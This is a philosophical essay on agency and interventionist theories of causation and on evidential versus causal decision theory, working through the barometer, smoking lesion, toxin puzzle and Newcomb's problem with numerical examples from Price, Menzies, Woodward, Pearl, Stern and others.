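He suggested that bringing in an agent gives A an independent history. When a barometer's needle falls in the ordinary way, the fall has a history in the weather, so an observer can reason back to low pressure and then forward to a storm. If the agent imagines the fall as her own free act, its history begins with her decision instead. She can then infer nothing about the pressure from the fall, so she can no longer use it to predict a storm in this way, though any effects of the fall itself remain.

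To see this in numbers, take the earlier barometer, but suppose that the pressure is low on half of all days instead of three in ten. As before, the needle falls with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise, and a storm follows with probability 0.8 when it is low and 0.1 otherwise. The needle therefore falls on half of all days, and on nine in ten of those days the pressure is low. For someone who watches the needle,

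P(storm | fall) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

P(storm | no fall) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

For someone who pushes the needle down by hand, the pressure is as likely to be low as on any other day:

P_fall(storm) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

The same sum also gives a storm probability of 0.45 if she holds the needle up, so making the needle fall isn't a means to a storm. The storm probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 stay the same throughout, and only the weights on the pressure change. Causal decision theory changes the weights in the same way, by weighting each hypothesis k by P(k), whatever the act.

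Now suppose that she could control the pressure itself, or produce and prevent storms at will.

| | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She watches the needle fall: chance of a storm | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| She makes the needle fall: chance of a storm | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| She makes the pressure low: chance of a storm | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| She watches a storm: chance of low pressure | 0.89 | 0.18 |
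| She makes a storm: chance of low pressure | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Low pressure and storms are excellent evidence of each other, but by this test low pressure causes storms and not the reverse. The test determines the direction of causation here without using the order of the events.

Calculating the second row seems to require causal knowledge, because one has to know to drop the needle's link to the pressure but keep the pressure's link to the storm. The agent can avoid relying on this knowledge by running an experiment. Each morning she tosses a coin, pushes the needle down on heads, holds it up on tails, and records whether a storm follows. Over many mornings, the frequency of storms will settle near 0.45 for both heads and tails, and she doesn't need any theory of barometers to find this out. Menzies and Price regard frequencies of this kind as the best evidence about agent probabilities,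 though a short run can mislead by chance.

### When a free act isn't enough

Setting the barometer by a coin toss matters more than setting it freely. The philosopher James Woodward, who has developed a rival theory based on interventions, imagines an experimenter who looks up the atmospheric pressure and freely sets the barometer to match. Nobody coerces her, and on some views of free will nothing determines her choice. Yet storms will follow on 80 per cent of the days when she pushes the needle down and on 10 per cent of the others. The needle's position is still correlated with storms, even though she set it freely and it doesn't cause them.

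Menzies and Price have a partial answer, because agent probabilities are assessed from the agent's own standpoint. This experimenter knows the pressure, so on a low-pressure day her probability for a storm is 0.8 whether or not she pushes the needle. For her, pushing it is useless as a means of bringing about a storm. The answer fails when people don't know what is influencing them. In another of Woodward's cases, quoted by Price (2014) in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, an experimenter decides which patients will get a drug, and their state of health subconsciously affects his decisions. He acts voluntarily and believes that his choices carry no information about who will recover, but they do.

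Placebo effects pose a different problem. Patients who swallow an inert drug may recover because they expect to, so giving them the drug raises the probability of recovery even though the drug itself does nothing. The inequality is correct in one respect, since handing out the pills is a means to recovery. The mistake would be to conclude that the chemical in the pills is the cause. The experimenter can test whether it is by giving the other patients a dummy pill instead of nothing, so whether the inequality holds depends on what she does when she refrains from A.

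Woodward's remedy is to replace the free act with an intervention and to state exactly what an intervention requires. A process I is an intervention on X, for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y, if it meets four conditions:

- I is the only cause of X, so that it overrides X's usual causes.
- I doesn't cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is also a cause of I.
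- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie between X and Y.

The placebo violates the second condition. The experimenter who matches the needle to the pressure violates the third, as does the experimenter who is influenced by his patients' health. None of the conditions refers to a person, so a lightning strike could meet them.

Price says Woodward is "entirely right" about these cases, and now treats an agent's first verdict as a presumption that she and others can correct, much as people learn to correct their judgements of colour in odd lighting.

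### Pearl's do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl reaches the same numbers by starting from causal relations rather than from an agent's probabilities. He describes a system with one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and an error term that covers everything left out. For the barometer, one equation gives the needle's position in terms of the pressure, and another does the same for the storm. To represent somebody forcing the needle down, Pearl replaces the needle's equation with "needle = fallen" and leaves the other equations alone. He marks the result with the operator "do". Here P(storm | fall) is 0.73 and P(storm | do(fall)) is 0.45, which is also the agent probability.

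Pearl's method shows why no quantity of passive observation need be enough. Let X be a runner's hours of training, Y her fitness and Z her speed in a race, and suppose that

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

where U and V are error terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V)

Together, the first equation and this new one imply exactly the same correlations between training, fitness and speed as the original pair. But if someone made her fitter by some means other than training, each extra unit of fitness would add *c* to her speed according to the original pair, and nothing according to the new pair. Observing more race results would never show which pair is correct, but a coach could find out by making her fitter without training.

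The three approaches differ in which causal facts they assume. Pearl starts with a causal model that includes any mechanism connecting X to Y. Woodward also assumes causal facts, about where the intervention came from and what else it affects, but leaves open whether X causes Y. This seems to be how experiments work, because an experimenter can know that she assigned pills at random without knowing what they do. Menzies and Price hoped to assume no causal facts. They relied on the experience, which everyone has from early childhood, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, though critics reply that "achieving" is already a causal idea.

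The disadvantage of starting without causal beliefs is that an agent has to try an intervention to learn its result, or rely on someone else who has tried it. Given the model, Pearl can calculate the figure of 0.45 before anyone has touched a barometer. Menzies eventually sided with Woodward on this point, and in a 2006 review of Woodward's book he recommended a notion of intervention that "bears its causal character on its face". Price did not follow him. He thinks the remaining difference from Woodward is whether one explains interventions through agency or agency through interventions.

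### What would have happened otherwise

Agent probabilities concern acts that are still open, but people also ask what would have happened if they had acted differently. Price's description of deliberation extends naturally to this question. A deliberator divides the facts into options and fixtures. Her options are whatever she thinks she can decide, directly or by means of something she does directly, and everything else is a fixture. Anything she knows, or could find out before choosing, has to be a fixture, because she can't rely on a fact in her deliberation and also treat it as hers to decide.

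To evaluate a counterfactual, an agent can imagine herself back at the moment of choice, treat the act as one of her options again, hold fixed whatever was fixed then, and work out the agent probability of the outcome given that act. This explains the disagreement between Ramsey's man with the cake and his critics. They disagree about P_eat(ill), the agent probability that he will be ill if he eats the cake, and they can still disagree afterwards because neither side's probability depended on whether he would actually eat it.

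If the pressure was low, the barometer needle fell and a storm came, would there still have been a storm had the needle stayed up? An observer might reason that the pressure would probably have been high, so there would probably have been no storm. Philosophers call this backtracking. Someone who imagines holding the needle up assumes the pressure is unchanged and concludes that the storm would have come anyway.

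David Lewis, whose account of counterfactuals is the best known, excludes most backtracking in another way. He considers the possible worlds where the supposition is true and asks what happens in the one most similar to ours. His standards of similarity usually favour a world that matches ours until shortly before the event and then departs from it by a "small miracle". The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that an intervention has much the same effect as the miracle, since both make the event happen independently of its usual causes. In its view, Lewis's standards succeed because they pick out roughly the relationships that people can exploit.

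The two methods still disagree in places. Suppose a radio picks up a station only when the dial is at 1.5, where it happens to be. Lewis has to accept that if the dial were somewhere between 1 and 3, the radio would pick up the station, because the most similar world in which the dial is in that range is the actual one. Someone who wanted to hear the station would need the interventionist reading, on which this conditional is false because most settings between 1 and 3 would lose the station.

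Pearl's equations can produce such answers mechanically, but only after someone has decided where to cut the causal network. The forum post *Decision theory* describes three plausible ways for an agent to set up such a network when she asks what would happen if she took an action she won't take.

Particular events are harder for the test to handle. In *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse*, Siriwardena discusses a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the broken glass. Just before the throws, someone who knew that Billy was about to throw wouldn't have thought the bottle more likely to break if Suzy threw too. So Suzy's throw fails the test, although it broke the bottle. If we apply the test to stone-throwing in general, her throw passes, but so does Billy's, which didn't break the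 bottle.

Interventionists handle some cases like this by combining interventions. Suppose that one gunman kills a man whom a second gunman would otherwise have shot. If we hold fixed the fact that the second gunman doesn't fire and vary what the first one does, the victim's death depends on the first gunman's shot. The same technique reveals causes whose effects cancel out. Exercise might reduce a man's weight by burning energy and increase it equally by making him hungry, so that exercising isn't a means of losing weight. If he also keeps what he eats fixed, exercise does reduce his weight. An agency theorist can borrow the technique by imagining two free acts instead of one, but she then has to say which facts to hold fixed, and the inequality doesn't specify which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such methods don't resolve every case for interventionists either.

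### Evidence or chance?

Menzies and Price never fully agreed about what kind of probability an agent probability is. Price takes it to be evidential, so P_A(B) measures how strongly the agent should expect B, from her own standpoint, supposing she does A. Menzies bases it on objective chance, the physical probability that B would have if A came about. Price recalls that Menzies was "more of a realist" and that their joint paper was partly a compromise.

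On both readings, the barometer needle doesn't cause the storm, but the reasons differ. On Menzies's reading, the chance of a storm is 0.8 on a low-pressure day and 0.1 on any other day, wherever the needle points. The figure of 0.45 is an average, which the agent needs only because she doesn't know which sort of day it is. The needle isn't a cause because moving it doesn't change the chance of a storm. On Price's reading, the needle isn't a cause because its position gives the agent no evidence about the pressure when she moves it herself.

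Price (2012), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, develops his view by comparing causation with chance. According to Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who knows that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, unless she has special evidence about the result, such as a report from a reliable fortune-teller. Price thinks that just as chance guides credence, causal beliefs guide the conditional credences of a person who is choosing. If she learns that A causes B, she learns that she should count her doing A as evidence for B. Price therefore describes causal and evidential decision theory as "objective and subjective faces of the same practical coin".

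Price and Liu ask whether it makes sense to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or whether A causes B because it makes sense to do A for the sake of B. They call the first view objectivist and the second subjectivist, and observe that causal decision theory, as usually understood, seems to presuppose the objectivist view.

Menzies's reading fits better with objectivism, but it may make the agent unnecessary. If there are already facts about what the chance of a storm would be if the needle moved, those facts are enough to separate causes from correlations, and acting is just a good way to discover them. Price's reading keeps the agent essential, but he has to explain why an agent's own act should give her no evidence about its causes. In the barometer case she can point to the coin she tossed, but the woman in the café hasn't tossed a coin, and she knows that her taste for the doughnut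 may well come from a Berlin childhood. One reply, the tickle defence, is that she can already feel the craving, so she learns nothing more about where she grew up by giving in to it.

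## Does setting aside credences about one's acts remove the misleading correlations?

A person can have no credence about what she will do and still have credences about what her act would indicate. The woman in the café might have no view about whether she will order the doughnut, yet have a credence of 0.8 that she grew up in Berlin if she orders it and 0.2 if she doesn't. Ramsey's account of conditional belief allows for this combination. Since EDT uses only the conditional credences, it still recommends the doughnut if she hopes she grew up in Berlin, even though she has no credence about whether she will order it.

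Her position changes if she also has an overall credence about her childhood, because that credence and the two conditional figures together fix her act credence, as in the earlier café calculation. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, concludes generally that an agent who has a credence in B but none in A must treat B as independent of A. This supplies the missing step only for events about which she has an overall credence, and she can't have one about everything. If doughnuts give her indigestion, an overall credence that she will have indigestion this afternoon would give her a credence that she will order one. She must instead have one credence in indigestion if she orders the doughnut and another if she doesn't.

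Peter Fishburn's decision models, which Spohn preferred, have this structure throughout, with a separate set of probabilities for each act and none for the acts themselves. They let the woman treat her childhood as she treats her indigestion, with 0.8 for one order, 0.2 for the other and no overall figure. To reach Ramsey's result, she has to keep her overall credence about her childhood while giving up the one about indigestion. The obvious reason for treating them differently is that her order can affect her digestion but not her childhood, and an agency theorist can't use that reason.

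The step from the claim about deliberation to the claim about causation therefore needs an extra premise. While an agent is deciding whether to do A, her credences must satisfy

P(C | A) = P(C | not-A)

for every cause C of her act, and for anything else that the act indicates only by way of its causes. Price and Menzies need this premise too, to deal with spurious correlations. Transparency doesn't supply it. A guest who settles the question of toast by asking whether he wants some is ignoring evidence about what he will do. The premise is about what his act is evidence of, and he could still learn something about himself from having decided.

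### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually test the premise on an imaginary disease. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a brain lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. One person in five has the desire. The lesion is present in 60 per cent of people with the desire and 10 per cent of people without it. Whether or not they have the lesion, 90 per cent of people with the desire smoke, as do 20 per cent of people without the desire. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are as follows.

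| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Desire, smokes | 108 | 72 |
| Desire, doesn't smoke | 12 | 8 |
| No desire, smokes | 16 | 144 |
| No desire, doesn't smoke | 64 | 576 |

There are 340 smokers, of whom 124 have the lesion, and 660 non-smokers, of whom 76 do, so the probability of the lesion is about 0.36 for a smoker and 0.12 for a non-smoker. Suppose a woman would gain 10 units of utility from smoking and lose 100 from having the lesion. If she uses these probabilities in the EDT formula, the higher probability of the lesion counts about 25 units against smoking and the pleasure counts 10 in its favour, so EDT advises her not to smoke. Most philosophers think this is bad advice, because abstaining won't remove a lesion.

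But the woman knows that she wants to smoke. Among people with that desire, the lesion is equally common in smokers (108 of 180, or 0.6) and non-smokers (12 of 20, also 0.6). Her desire is evidence that she has the lesion, but smoking is no further evidence of it, so EDT now agrees with CDT that she should smoke. This argument is called the tickle defence, after the feeling, or "tickle", that screens off the lesion from the act. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s.

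The defence is attractive to an agency theorist because someone with the table could find the two fractions without knowing what causes what. An agent who knows about the desire can also still treat the act as evidence of its effects. If smoking makes people cough, smokers will still cough more than non-smokers among people with the desire. The agent's credences then distinguish the lesion from the cough in the way that Ramsey wanted.

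However, the defence does not depend on the absence of act credences. The woman can be 90 per cent confident that she will smoke, and the lesion's probability is still 0.6 whether or not she smokes. The lesion is independent of smoking in her credences because she has added a piece of evidence, without setting any aside.

The defence also has to work for every common cause, not just this one. Eells thinks it does because, as Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, he assumes that such causes lead a rational person to act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. If she knows those beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the cause from her act. Eells also assumes that the agent believes this account of how the cause works. Since that belief is causal, an agent who relies on it to justify the premise already has the idea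 of a cause.

### The agent's own standpoint

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern groups Price's 1986 defence of EDT with Eells's, because both philosophers argued that an agent's available evidence screens off her act from states she can't affect. In 1991 Price appealed instead to the idea that, from the agent's own standpoint, her act has no history before her decision.

One argument for this starts from the source of the table's frequencies, which describe people who mostly smoked because they wanted to. If all 1,000 people studied the table and abstained because of it, the abstainers would include everyone with the lesion. The probability of the lesion for an abstainer would then be 0.2, the same as for anybody, so abstaining would not be evidence about the lesion. The woman therefore can't assume that figures for unreflective smokers apply to someone who acts on those figures.

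This is a good reason to be careful with the table, but it doesn't establish independence in general. People differ in how easily an argument persuades them. If those who badly want to smoke are harder to persuade, the people who abstain after reading the table will have the lesion less often than the others, and the woman's own abstaining will again be evidence that she doesn't have it. She could answer that she already knows how badly she wants to smoke, but that is Eells's defence. Without that defence, she is only supposing that her act has no earlier history, which may be false.

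*Egan and Agents* makes the pretence explicit. It proposes that an agent who can tell that EDT would mislead her adopt "fictive conditional credences" for the purpose of deciding. This may well give good advice, but an agency theorist would still have to explain, without mentioning causes, how the agent can tell which of her real credences mislead.

### Hidden motives

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also apply to people who can't tell how strong their desires are before they act.

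Incomplete self-knowledge can even make the problem worse. Suppose the woman is only 80 per cent sure that she has the desire, and takes the frequencies in the table to apply to her. Her credence in the lesion should then be 0.57 if she smokes and 0.27 if she doesn't. That gap of about 0.31 is wider than the 0.25 gap for someone with no idea whether she has the desire. With the utilities above, EDT would recommend smoking only if she were at least about 97 per cent sure of her desire.

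Huttegger replies that any theory of rational choice idealizes, and that CDT also demands a lot, since it requires an agent to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses. He also cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs, so someone may have access to their motives without being able to describe them. This reply is fair if the aim is to compare the best versions of two decision theories, but it helps an agency theorist less. An agency theory of causation has to apply to ordinary people, who often misjudge their own motives but still distinguish causes from symptoms.

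Even an agent with good access to her motives may need time to take them into account. Brian Skyrms modelled this process for Newcomb's problem, and his model also applies to smoking. As in the earlier choice between a doughnut and a croissant, the agent grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. But here the gap between her two conditional credences shrinks to zero as she becomes certain what she will do. Suppose she starts undecided, with a gap of 0.25. Abstaining looks better by 15 units, so she becomes more confident that she will abstain, and the gap narrows. When it reaches 0.10, the two acts look equally good. If she became any more confident that she would abstain, smoking would look better and her confidence would fall again. She therefore remains inclined to abstain but never becomes certain that she will.

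Huttegger thinks this agent stops reflecting too soon. As long as her act still seems to carry information about the lesion, she has a reason to go on examining her motives, even when the acts look equally good. He replaces Skyrms's assumption with the assumption that the gap keeps closing as she reflects, however sure she is of her choice. She then passes the sticking point and ends up agreeing with CDT. Huttegger expects the gap to close if the agent acts "with integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. It may never close for someone who suspects that other factors influence her. He describes his result as more modest than Ramsey's thesis, because it allows that a person's act is sometimes evidence for her about the past.

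### Causes that act on the choice itself

So far the lesion has affected smoking only through the desire. Suppose it also weakens self-control, so that among people with the desire, 95 per cent of those with the lesion smoke, but only 82.5 per cent of those without it. The overall rate for people with the desire is still 90 per cent. For a woman who knows she has the desire, the probability of the lesion is now 0.57 / 0.90, or about 0.63, if she smokes, and 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.30, if she doesn't. So even if she knows her desires perfectly, her choice still gives her evidence about whether she has the lesion.

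Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT in a 2014 book, accepts the tickle defence when a common cause works through beliefs and desires that the agent knows about, but he argues that it doesn't cover cases in which people reason alike. In one such case, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 in front of them, which they can take or leave, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. If Alice thinks that they reason alike, her leaving the money is evidence that Bob will leave his. EDT advises her to leave it if the probability that they choose alike exceeds 50.05 per cent. Knowing what she wants doesn't remove the correlation, because the correlation depends on what she does with that knowledge.

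Ahmed uses another example to challenge the idea that an agent may treat her act as irrelevant to the past. Suppose Alice is sure that past causes determine her choices, and let P be the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Alice takes Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Alice takes Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

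If P has the same probability whichever bet she takes, Bet 1 is better, since it pays $9 more whether P is true or false. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out from the description of the bets, without any statistics about other people, so treating P as independent of her choice seems to lead her to the wrong bet.

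Someone who accepts Price's view of causation could take Bet 2 and say that, from Alice's standpoint, she can bring P about. But they would then be giving up Ramsey's claim that a present decision is irrelevant to every past event. A defender of independence could also object that P isn't an ordinary past event, like a childhood in Berlin, because it describes the past in terms of what it leads Alice to do now. That reply restricts the premise to ordinary past events, and the restriction needs its own justification.

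### Spohn's models

Spohn's later paper *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* gives the fullest argument from the absence of act credences to independence. It represents a decision with a graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. A variable can have arrows leading into it only if the model contains its probability given the variables those arrows come from. A model without act probabilities has no such conditional probabilities for acts, so no arrows lead into them.

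Spohn then applies the causal Markov condition, which requires each variable to be probabilistically independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. In these graphs an act has no causes, so it is independent of everything except its effects. In the smoking example, the lesion's probability becomes 0.2 whether or not the agent smokes. Pearl's method gives the same figure.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the Markov condition. Consider an agent whose probability for the lesion is 0.36 if she smokes and 0.12 if she doesn't. Her model has no act probabilities either. Spohn can exclude this model only because it fits no graph in which every arrow runs forwards in time and the Markov condition holds. He is entitled to both requirements because he is describing how an agent with causal beliefs should decide. An agency theorist who adopted them would be assuming the direction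 of causation that Ramsey hoped to explain.

Spohn himself came to think that the argument omits the agent's decision, by which he means the state of mind that ends in an intention. An agent can think about her own decision, and it may have effects besides the act. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist offers a man $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make him ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check his intention, and he keeps the money whether or not he drinks. If he makes a firm decision that night, it causes both a favourable reading and the next day's drink. If the graph omits the decision, drinking appears to influence a reading that came before it. Spohn draws an arrow from the act to the reading, but he attributes it to their common cause, the decision, and not to backwards causation.

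He makes the same point about smoking. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, Spohn thinks that a rational person wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. This seems right only if she can still avoid the harmful state. If that state is a craving she already has, it will have done its damage whether or not she smokes. But if it is a resolution to smoke, she can decline to form it, and the correlation between smoking and cancer is a useful guide to what she should resolve.

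### Stern's genuine choices

The philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that an agent should treat her options as interventions and apply the EDT formula to intervening rather than to acting. The Markov condition implies that intervening to smoke is no evidence of a lesion. Reuben Stern, who develops this approach, recognizes that an agent may have good reason to think she isn't intervening. He answers that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the factors she is considering, and that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. She should therefore decide as if she were intervening, however unlikely that is.

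Stern shows in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that setting aside credences about one's acts does not always remove the misleading correlations. A burglar picks one of 1,000 houses at random and will break down its door if he needs to. A woman's infallible crystal ball shows that her own door will be down tomorrow. If she leaves the door alone, the burglar has almost certainly chosen her house. If she kicks it down herself, the chance that he chose her house is 1 in 1,000. Her kick is an intervention and has no effect on his choice, but it is strong evidence that he chose another house, because she already knows that the door will be down, which is a common effect of the kick and the burglary.

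To solve this, Stern adds a requirement from Ramsey that an agent must treat her choice as evidentially irrelevant to anything she regards as settled, including facts about the future. She should reason as if the door will be down for some reason unconnected with her choice, and then she has nothing to gain by kicking it.

This requirement concerns only evidence, as an agency theorist might want, but it isn't enough to deal with the smoking case. By "settled" Stern means what the agent treats as known. He points out that if she doesn't know whether she has the gene for cancer, her choice can meet the requirement and still be correlated with the gene. He therefore also needs to require that nothing under consideration causes her choice. Ramsey's claim was stronger, since it covered every past event, known or unknown, but he gave no argument for including the unknown ones.

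Learning that one event has occurred can also change an agent's credence in another event that is causally independent of it. In an example from Stern, one meteorologist gives a probability of 0.8 both to rain in New Orleans and to bad air in Shanghai tomorrow, and another gives 0.4 to both. They agree that neither event influences the other. Someone who trusts them equally should have a credence of 0.6 in bad air. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, she should trust the first meteorologist more, and her credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67. In the same way, an act could change an agent's credence about a disease by changing her mind about which theory of the disease is right.

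Stern closes this gap with a condition on the chance of the act. Suppose that the agent gives each hypothesis *i* a weight wᵢ, that A and B are independent on every hypothesis, and that every hypothesis gives A the same chance *c*. Then

P(B | A) = Σᵢ wᵢ · c · Pᵢ(B) / Σᵢ wᵢ · c = Σᵢ wᵢ · Pᵢ(B) = P(B)

Since every hypothesis made the act equally likely, performing it supports none of them over the others. Stern considers two ways to guarantee this. The first requires the agent to be certain of the chance that she will choose each option. Under the second, which also handles cases like the crystal ball, a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. He grants that the second condition may be naive. The woman who wants to smoke, and has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, doesn't meet it.

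Both conditions are hard to reconcile with the DARC thesis. If the agent matches her credences to the chances, as Stern thinks she should, she has a credence of *c* that she will perform the act. Her act is irrelevant to the hypotheses because it has the same definite probability on all of them, not because it has no probability.

### Joyce's answer to Jeffrey

Richard Jeffrey, the founder of modern EDT, came to a similar view of genuine choice late in his career. He argued that people in Newcomb problems have so much evidence linking their acts to states of the world that they can't see their choices as causes of the outcomes. He concluded that they can't regard themselves as choosing freely, and so the problems aren't decisions.

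In 2007 Joyce replied that Jeffrey had overlooked an agent's epistemic freedom. In Joyce's view, the evidence an agent creates by deciding outweighs any earlier correlation, so she can see her choice as free and faces a real decision.

Joyce doesn't conclude that the correlation disappears. He thinks that Newcomb problems are real decisions in which EDT goes wrong, which requires the act to remain evidence of something it doesn't cause. The two parts of his view are consistent. Suppose that a woman who doesn't know whether she has the desire keeps her conditional credences at 0.36 and 0.12, and is free to give smoking any credence *x*. Her credence in the lesion is then

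0.36*x* + 0.12(1 − *x*)

and it rises to 0.36 as she makes up her mind to smoke. She has complete freedom about *x*, but the link between smoking and the lesion is unchanged. Joyce can therefore accept that a deliberating agent may ignore the evidence about her act, reject the step to independence, and rely on causal beliefs to tell her that the link doesn't matter.

### When the step holds

The premise is true of some agents. An agent's act is irrelevant to its causes, from her point of view, if those causes influence her choice only through states of mind she knows about. She must also have no other evidence that connects the act with its causes, such as news from a crystal ball or doubts about which causal theory is right. If she lets a coin decide, she doesn't need to know those states of mind. None of this depends on whether she has a credence about the act.

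An agent can be in this position without having the idea of a cause, like someone with the smoking table. It is harder to see how she could expect to be in it whenever she chooses without already having beliefs about what influences her choices. She could adopt independence as a rule for deliberating, as Stern recommends, but she would then sometimes ignore good evidence. If a Berlin childhood affects the woman's order only by giving her a taste for the doughnut, and she can feel how strong that taste is, ordering one gives her no further evidence about where she grew up. But if such a childhood also makes her order the doughnut out of a habit she has never noticed, her order is still evidence about where she grew up.

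## What should an agent believe about causes when her choice has been predicted?

Newcomb's problem, like the doughnut example, raises the question of whether an agent may treat her own choice as evidence about something that has already happened. Suppose that 100 people take only the opaque box and 100 take both, and that the predictor is right about 99 people in each group. The one-box group collects $99 million in total. The two-box group collects 99 × $1,000 + $1,001,000, or $1.1 million. The averages, $990,000 and $11,000, are the values that EDT gives to the two choices. But everyone who takes one box leaves $1,000 behind, so CDT favours taking both, whatever an agent's credence *q* that the million is already there.

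CDT gets this result by assuming that the agent's choice has no influence on the prediction. An agency theorist can't simply assume that, because she wants to work out the causal facts from the agent's own probabilities. If the agent's probability that the million is there is 0.99 supposing she takes one box and 0.01 supposing she takes both, then taking one box is a means to the million being there. The agency theory therefore counts it as a cause, even though the predictor filled the box yesterday. If the agent instead follows Ramsey and treats her decision as irrelevant to the past, both probabilities are *q*, and her choice doesn't cause the million to be there.

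### The dancing chief

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett argued in 1954, and again in 1964, that it could make sense to act for the sake of something in the past. In the later paper, "Bringing About the Past", he imagines a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days coming home. Observers go with them and tell the chief afterwards whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunting is over after four.

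A natural objection is that by the fifth day the men either have been brave or haven't, so dancing is either redundant or useless. Dummett replies that, by the same reasoning, people shouldn't take shelter in an air raid, since either they are going to be killed or they aren't. Nobody accepts this argument about the future, so anyone who uses it about the past needs a further reason.

Dummett takes another challenge more seriously. Suppose the observers hurry home and report that the men were cowards, and someone then asks the chief to dance. If he dances and the report is true, he has less reason to think that dancing goes with bravery. If he finds that on such occasions he can never manage to dance, dancing isn't fully in his power. Dummett concludes that the chief can't hold all three of these beliefs: that dancing goes with bravery, that he can dance whenever he chooses, and that he can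 find out beforehand how the men behaved. He can keep the first two if he gives up the third.

Price points out that the same condition applies to the future. If someone knew what effect her act would have, she could refrain from the act and prove herself wrong. People seldom notice this, because they assume that they can't know the effects of their acts in advance but can, in principle, know the past. Newcomb's problem meets Dummett's condition only because the box is opaque. If it were transparent, an agent could look inside and do the opposite of what the predictor forecast.

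### Crystal balls

David Lewis thought that a rational agent would take both boxes. But his Principal Principle, under which people should match their credences to known chances, has an exception for information from the future. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, he describes a coin with an off-centre weight that has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If someone is nonetheless sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50 per cent, Lewis thinks her credence in heads should be 0.5, because knowing the chance makes the coin's record irrelevant. But if a reliable crystal ball shows the coin landing heads, as in an example from *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, her credence should be close to 1. Lewis called such evidence "inadmissible", meaning that the principle doesn't cover it, not that people should ignore it.

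In 2012 Price argued that this exception fits badly with taking both boxes. In his example, God offers an agent a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if she correctly calls heads and $50 if she correctly calls tails. Given the coin's chances, the expected value of calling heads is $50 and that of calling tails is $25. But Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully tells her that the coin will land tails 99 per cent of the times she bets. Given his figures, the expected value of calling heads is $1 and that of calling tails is $49.50. Lewis's view of crystal balls implies that she should call tails.

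Price then lets her decline to bet. She now learns from Satan only that tails has a probability of 0.99 *if she bets*. CDT excludes what an act merely indicates, so Price thinks it has to go back to the chance of 0.5 and recommend heads. Lewis therefore has three unattractive choices. He can recommend heads in both games and ignore the crystal ball, recommend tails in both and abandon CDT, or say that the right bet depends on whether she could have turned down free money.

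In a final version, an opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take only this box or also take a visible $1,000. Satan's crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails in 99 per cent of cases where people take only the opaque box, and heads in 99 per cent of cases where they also take the $1,000. The payoffs and conditional credences are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Price asks why, if crystal balls should guide a bet on a coin, they shouldn't also guide this choice.

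Price's solution borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, who describes chance as an expert on how evidence bears on what will happen. Such an expert would take Satan's news into account, so on Hall's view the news changes the chances and no evidence is inadmissible. Taking one box then raises the chance of tails, and people ordinarily say that an act that raises the chance of something helps to bring it about. Price turns this into a general account he calls EviCausalism. According to this account, B depends causally on A if and only if an expert calculating what A is worth to the agent on EDT would give B a different probability on the supposition that she does A.

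In Newcomb's problem, the million then depends causally on the agent's choice, and CDT agrees with EDT that she should take one box. Price doesn't insist on this use of "cause". Someone could keep the traditional use and admit exceptions to CDT, as Lewis kept his notion of chance and admitted exceptions to the Principal Principle. Price objects only to keeping the traditional notion without allowing exceptions. He compares this with insisting on even odds for a coin toss after a trustworthy crystal ball has shown the result.

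### Price and Liu's dilemma

Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, develop the argument using Dummett's example from 1954. A man notices that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it contains no bill. This continues for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem. The envelope already contains a bill or doesn't, and either way he saves tuppence by keeping quiet.

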